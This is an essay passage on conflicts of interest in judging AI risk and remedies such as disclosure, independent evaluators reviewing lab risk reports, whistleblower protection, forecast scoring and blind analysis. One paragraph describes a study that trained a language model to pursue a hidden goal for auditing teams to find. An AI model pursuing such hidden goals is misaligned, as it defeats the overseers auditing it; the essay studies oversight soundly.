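People who suspect they are biased can't tell for sure by introspection, but they know things about themselves that critics don't. They can compare their present opinion with what they wrote before they took their job, or notice which papers they read closely for mistakes and which they simply accepted.

An accusation of bias is not by itself a reason to change one's mind, since anyone can make one. Some suspicions are better founded but still inconclusive. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi discusses "gray cases", in which people learn of a suspect influence on a belief and worry about it, but don't have enough reason to give the belief up. Yarandi argues that they then have a practical reason to do something about the worry. A lab engineer might keep her estimate of AI risk for now, but spend a weekend going through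 the best case against it with someone outside the industry.

Ballantyne points to recusal, as when journal editors step aside from decisions in which they might be biased. Carlsmith planned to judge for himself whether his Anthropic shares had become a problem, but he could leave that decision to someone who owns no shares in the company. Recusal works best for a single decision, such as whether to release a model. If every expert with a stake stepped back from the whole question of AI risk, few experts would remain.

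Modesty can also mislead the public if only some people practise it. Suppose a safety researcher thinks the arguments support a p(doom) of 10%, but halves it because nearly all her friends are worried about AI. If she publishes only the 5%, readers who know about her friends may halve it again. She would do better to give both numbers and explain the difference.

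## Remedies for distorted judgment and how well they work

People who correct for their own bias have to guess its size, and the bias can affect the guess. Employers, funders and governments can try other remedies, but each one blocks only some of the ways incentives influence what people say publicly. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers may help engineers voice their fears about AI, but it doesn't correct the judgment of those who have talked themselves out of being afraid.

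| Remedy | Route it can block | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing a conflict | Strategic statement, if listeners discount enough | Sincere bias, and listeners who can't tell how much to discount |
| Cash pay or selling shares | Self-persuasion and strategic statement for money | Salary, friends and reputation |
| Independent evaluators | Self-persuasion and strategic statement inside a company | The evaluators' own leanings, and whatever the company withholds |
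| Protected speech | Amplification of only the convenient employees | Doubts that nobody has, or that no law covers |
| Scored forecasts and blind analysis | Self-persuasion | Questions that nobody can score |
| Several funders | Selection and amplification | Beliefs that all the funders share |

### Disclosing the conflict

Almost every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*, perhaps because disclosure is easy. It is meant to help people discount what a speaker with a stake says. Carlsmith disclosed his Anthropic shares in a public post. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

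*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested the disclosure of advisers' incentives on 147 students, using jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Some estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses were shown a note in large bold type disclosing this.

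The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation on the experiment gives these results:

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

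Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00. Estimators may have trusted the advice less, but the gap between it and their guesses grew by only about $2.50, and that change could have been due to chance. Cain and colleagues suggest that the advice got worse because advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned.

In this experiment, the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice often pushed them towards the truth. After disclosure, their average guess was almost exactly right, but individual errors grew because the guesses were more scattered. Cain and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of houses in Pittsburgh and advisers had good information. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when their interest was hidden and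 $255,394 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500.

Later experiments differ on how often disclosure backfires. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found that listeners discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) concludes that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. But clients can punish bad advisers by going elsewhere only if they find out who misled them, and people listening to forecasts of extinction can't find that out. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying.

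Most people in the AI dispute are probably not lying, so their disclosures may help less than the favourable experiments suggest. Readers can learn from a funders' page that an AI safety group gets most of its money from people who fear AI, but not how far to adjust the group's estimates. Numbers are also hard to forget. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students saw a suggested answer, sometimes with a warning that it came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. The warning made no significant difference to how much the suggestion influenced their answers. A p(doom) of 10%, or Huang's 0%, may likewise keep influencing readers after they learn what the speaker owns.

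Disclosure is still useful, because readers can't allow for a stake they don't know about. It would help more if a lab's risk report came with an outsider's review. Critics who take consulting fees or own chip shares could also disclose them.

### Removing the stake

Wall Street offers some evidence on what happens when people lose a reason to be biased. In the 1990s, banks wanted fees from the companies whose shares their analysts rated. According to Cain, "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" recommendations by about 6 to 1 early in the decade and 50 to 1 by its end. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy, 11 of the 16 analysts who followed it still recommended buying its shares.

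US regulators then made banks separate their analysts from the staff who sought those fees. Ohad Kadan and colleagues reported in 2009 that analysts whose banks did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to be optimistic about it, but were still reluctant to be pessimistic. The stock market had also crashed in the meantime, so the rules may not explain all of the improvement.

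Anthropic tries to remove financial stakes from its highest level of oversight. Trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who can elect most of the board, may not directly hold its stock. The rule would still allow a trustee to own a fund that holds Anthropic shares, or to work for a charity that hopes for donations from the founders. It also can't make trustees use their powers. Having no shares removes a financial reason to ignore problems but doesn't create one to look for them. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

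A lab could pay its safety staff entirely in cash. A researcher who delayed a product and knocked 10% off the share price would then lose nothing directly. But if she concluded that the company should stop building frontier models, she might lose her job, her salary and daily contact with most of her friends. Cash pay therefore reduces bias in ordinary safety decisions more than in the most important one. It may not correct beliefs she has already formed, since people in the courtroom experiments stayed biased after their roles ended.

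Owning no shares may not stop the public from doubting a person's motives. Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and critics continued to accuse him of using fear to sell its products. Letting safety staff keep some shares may also help them persuade colleagues. A researcher who asks for a costly delay can say that she will lose money too, and her colleagues may listen more readily. This works less well with people outside the company, who disagree about which statements help the company.

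Safety organisations can't pay staff in a way that makes them indifferent to whether AI is dangerous, but funders can reduce what staff stand to lose by reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Grants that last several years regardless of results would give a researcher time to report that a danger was small and find other work. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, which should make METR less dependent on pleasing anyone with its next result. A critic who owns shares in a chipmaker can sell them, but would still have a reputation for scepticism to protect.

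### Who pays the evaluator

An outside evaluator can check a company's judgment, but the company often chooses and pays the evaluator. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

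For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to pay. Rechecking would be harder for AI, because a second team can measure smoke from the same chimney but may not agree on how to measure danger.

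METR refuses money from AI companies and their staff, which gives it some of the independence that the Gujarat auditors gained. But it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free access to the labs' models. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it also competes with the labs for staff, so some of its employees may be thinking about a future job at a lab.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) restates the company's rule against evaluators with a financial stake in Anthropic, and announces that a METR team has access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 and so has more to lose by offending it.

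### What the evaluator may see and publish

METR has criticised Anthropic's reasoning even when it agreed with the conclusion. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR had reason to distrust such surveys because, in its own trial with early-2025 tools, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

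Anthropic's control over METR's text changed during the autumn. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of the model Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto it, though Anthropic made no redactions. In November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material.

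METR staff had by then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They could compare the public and private versions of the August risk report. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. One of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

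METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording was accurate if the figure was 1.97, yet it would have led most readers to imagine a lower number, and an outsider could not have noticed this without the private version.

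Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, so readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and an evaluator's leanings can most affect a judgment when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic said the missing details could speed up other developers, which is an equally good reason for secrecy on safety and commercial grounds.

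METR estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but published results from other reasonable analyses of the benchmark scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. Including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees, that free tokens are worth a lot of money, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

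Gyges wrote in September. Two weeks before Anthropic's share sale, METR publicly contradicted the company, so friendship evidently doesn't prevent criticism. But METR said AI was advancing faster than Anthropic had claimed, which many people in the safety field would readily believe. Saying just as plainly that a lab had exaggerated a danger would be a harder test of METR's independence. In METR's favour, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that its team had not expected a large acceleration.

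Gyges's point about access is the hardest to answer, because an evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid upsetting it too much. A government could require access and assign evaluators, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Mowshowitz also supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Labs could give the same access to a second team that includes people who doubt the danger. If both teams interpreted the redacted evidence the same way, outsiders would have much less reason to worry about METR's leanings. Safety groups could also let sceptics inspect the tests the groups chose not to publish.

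### Protecting people who speak

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers can't punish them for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone inside the company with power to act. The law doesn't cover posts on social media, so it wouldn't have protected Coxon's thread.

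The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and it lets people go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. But it only covers reports of breaches, so it doesn't protect staff who speak up because they are badly frightened by something their lab is doing within the rules.

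US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company's conduct is otherwise legal, and employers could not make them sign the protection away. OpenAI has also dropped the non-disparagement terms in its contracts, and Anthropic later said, in July 2024, that it would not enforce such terms against anyone raising safety concerns.

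Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees who report wrongdoing need protection. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 fraud cases at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of the frauds that were brought to light by someone other than management. Of the employees who exposed fraud and were publicly named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed. In health care, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

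Governments could offer rewards for warnings about AI, but these would be harder to verify than reports of fraud, which investigators can check against the accounts. Paying people for forecasts of catastrophe would give them a reason to be alarmed, and no one could show that they were wrong.

All these laws are much more useful to someone who thinks an employer understates a danger than to someone who thinks it exaggerates one. An employee of a safety nonprofit who thinks its warnings are exaggerated usually has no breach to report. Funders of safety nonprofits, and of think tanks that campaign against regulation, could help by giving grants only to organisations that leave current and former staff free to criticise them.

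### Scoring forecasts

Scoring a forecast gives the forecaster a reason not to say something convenient that she doesn't believe. Suppose she gives an event probability p and receives a prize of 1 − (1 − p)² if it happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. If she thinks the probability is q, she maximizes her expected prize by answering q.

Extinction breaks this rule, because nobody would be left to pay the prize or collect it. Her expected prize is then only:

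(1 − q) × (1 − p²)

A forecaster who is paid only if humanity survives does best by answering zero, whatever she believes. If she believes extinction has a 20% chance, an honest answer earns her 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.77 on average, while an answer of zero earns 0.80.

Bets have the same problem unless the worried person gets the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. The terms reveal very little about either man's beliefs, though, because doubling money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, which someone with no fear of AI might accept on an ordinary loan.

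The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. This method can produce scores long before the predicted event. But if both groups share a bias, forecasters score best when their predictions reflect it.

Forecasters can be scored directly on nearer events, such as whether a model will pass a particular test or a government will pass a particular law. These scores would expose a lab leader who keeps promising too much, and a critic who keeps predicting that AI will soon stop improving. They may do less to change how people think, since larger prizes for accuracy barely reduced bias among the debaters or the people waiting for shocks. The scores would mainly help listeners decide whom to trust, although a good record of predicting benchmark results is only indirect evidence about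 extinction.

### Committing to a method before seeing the answer

Researchers who register their method in advance can't choose whichever analysis gives the result they want. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart disease trials funded by one American institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome. Treatments had also improved by then, which made further benefits harder to show, but the fall is very large.

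Setting criteria in advance also helps with company promises. Anthropic had written down its early warning threshold before METR examined the August report, so METR could ask whether the models had crossed it. Without that commitment, the argument would have been about what "fast" means. The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk similarly asked both camps to name in advance the events that would change their minds.

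Blind analysis goes further by hiding the answer from the people looking for it. In 2010, leaders of the LIGO project secretly added a fake gravitational wave to its data. The other scientists spent months analyzing it and had a paper ready before they learned that the signal was fake. The exercise showed that their methods could find a signal without their knowing which answer anyone wanted.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did something similar in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams, who did not know the goal, to investigate. Three teams found it. To test for bias as well as skill, a future version could include several ordinary models with no hidden goal. Researchers who expect deception might report it in some of the ordinary models, and researchers who expect good behaviour might overlook the planted goal. The organisers could count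 both kinds of mistake because they would know which model had the hidden goal.

### Money from several sources

Having more funders gives researchers other sources of money if one funder dislikes their conclusions. METR's supporters include charitable foundations, pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute, so no single donor could easily close it by withdrawing. Funds that share donors offer less protection, which matters in AI safety because its funding is concentrated. Even financially separate donors can share a fear of AI, and a researcher who stopped being afraid might lose support from all of them.

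Funders with opposing interests would offer better protection. A chipmaker and a safety charity could pay equal shares for a test, approve its design together and give up any right to stop publication. They would probably argue about the design for months, and each would have to explain its objections before it knew the result.
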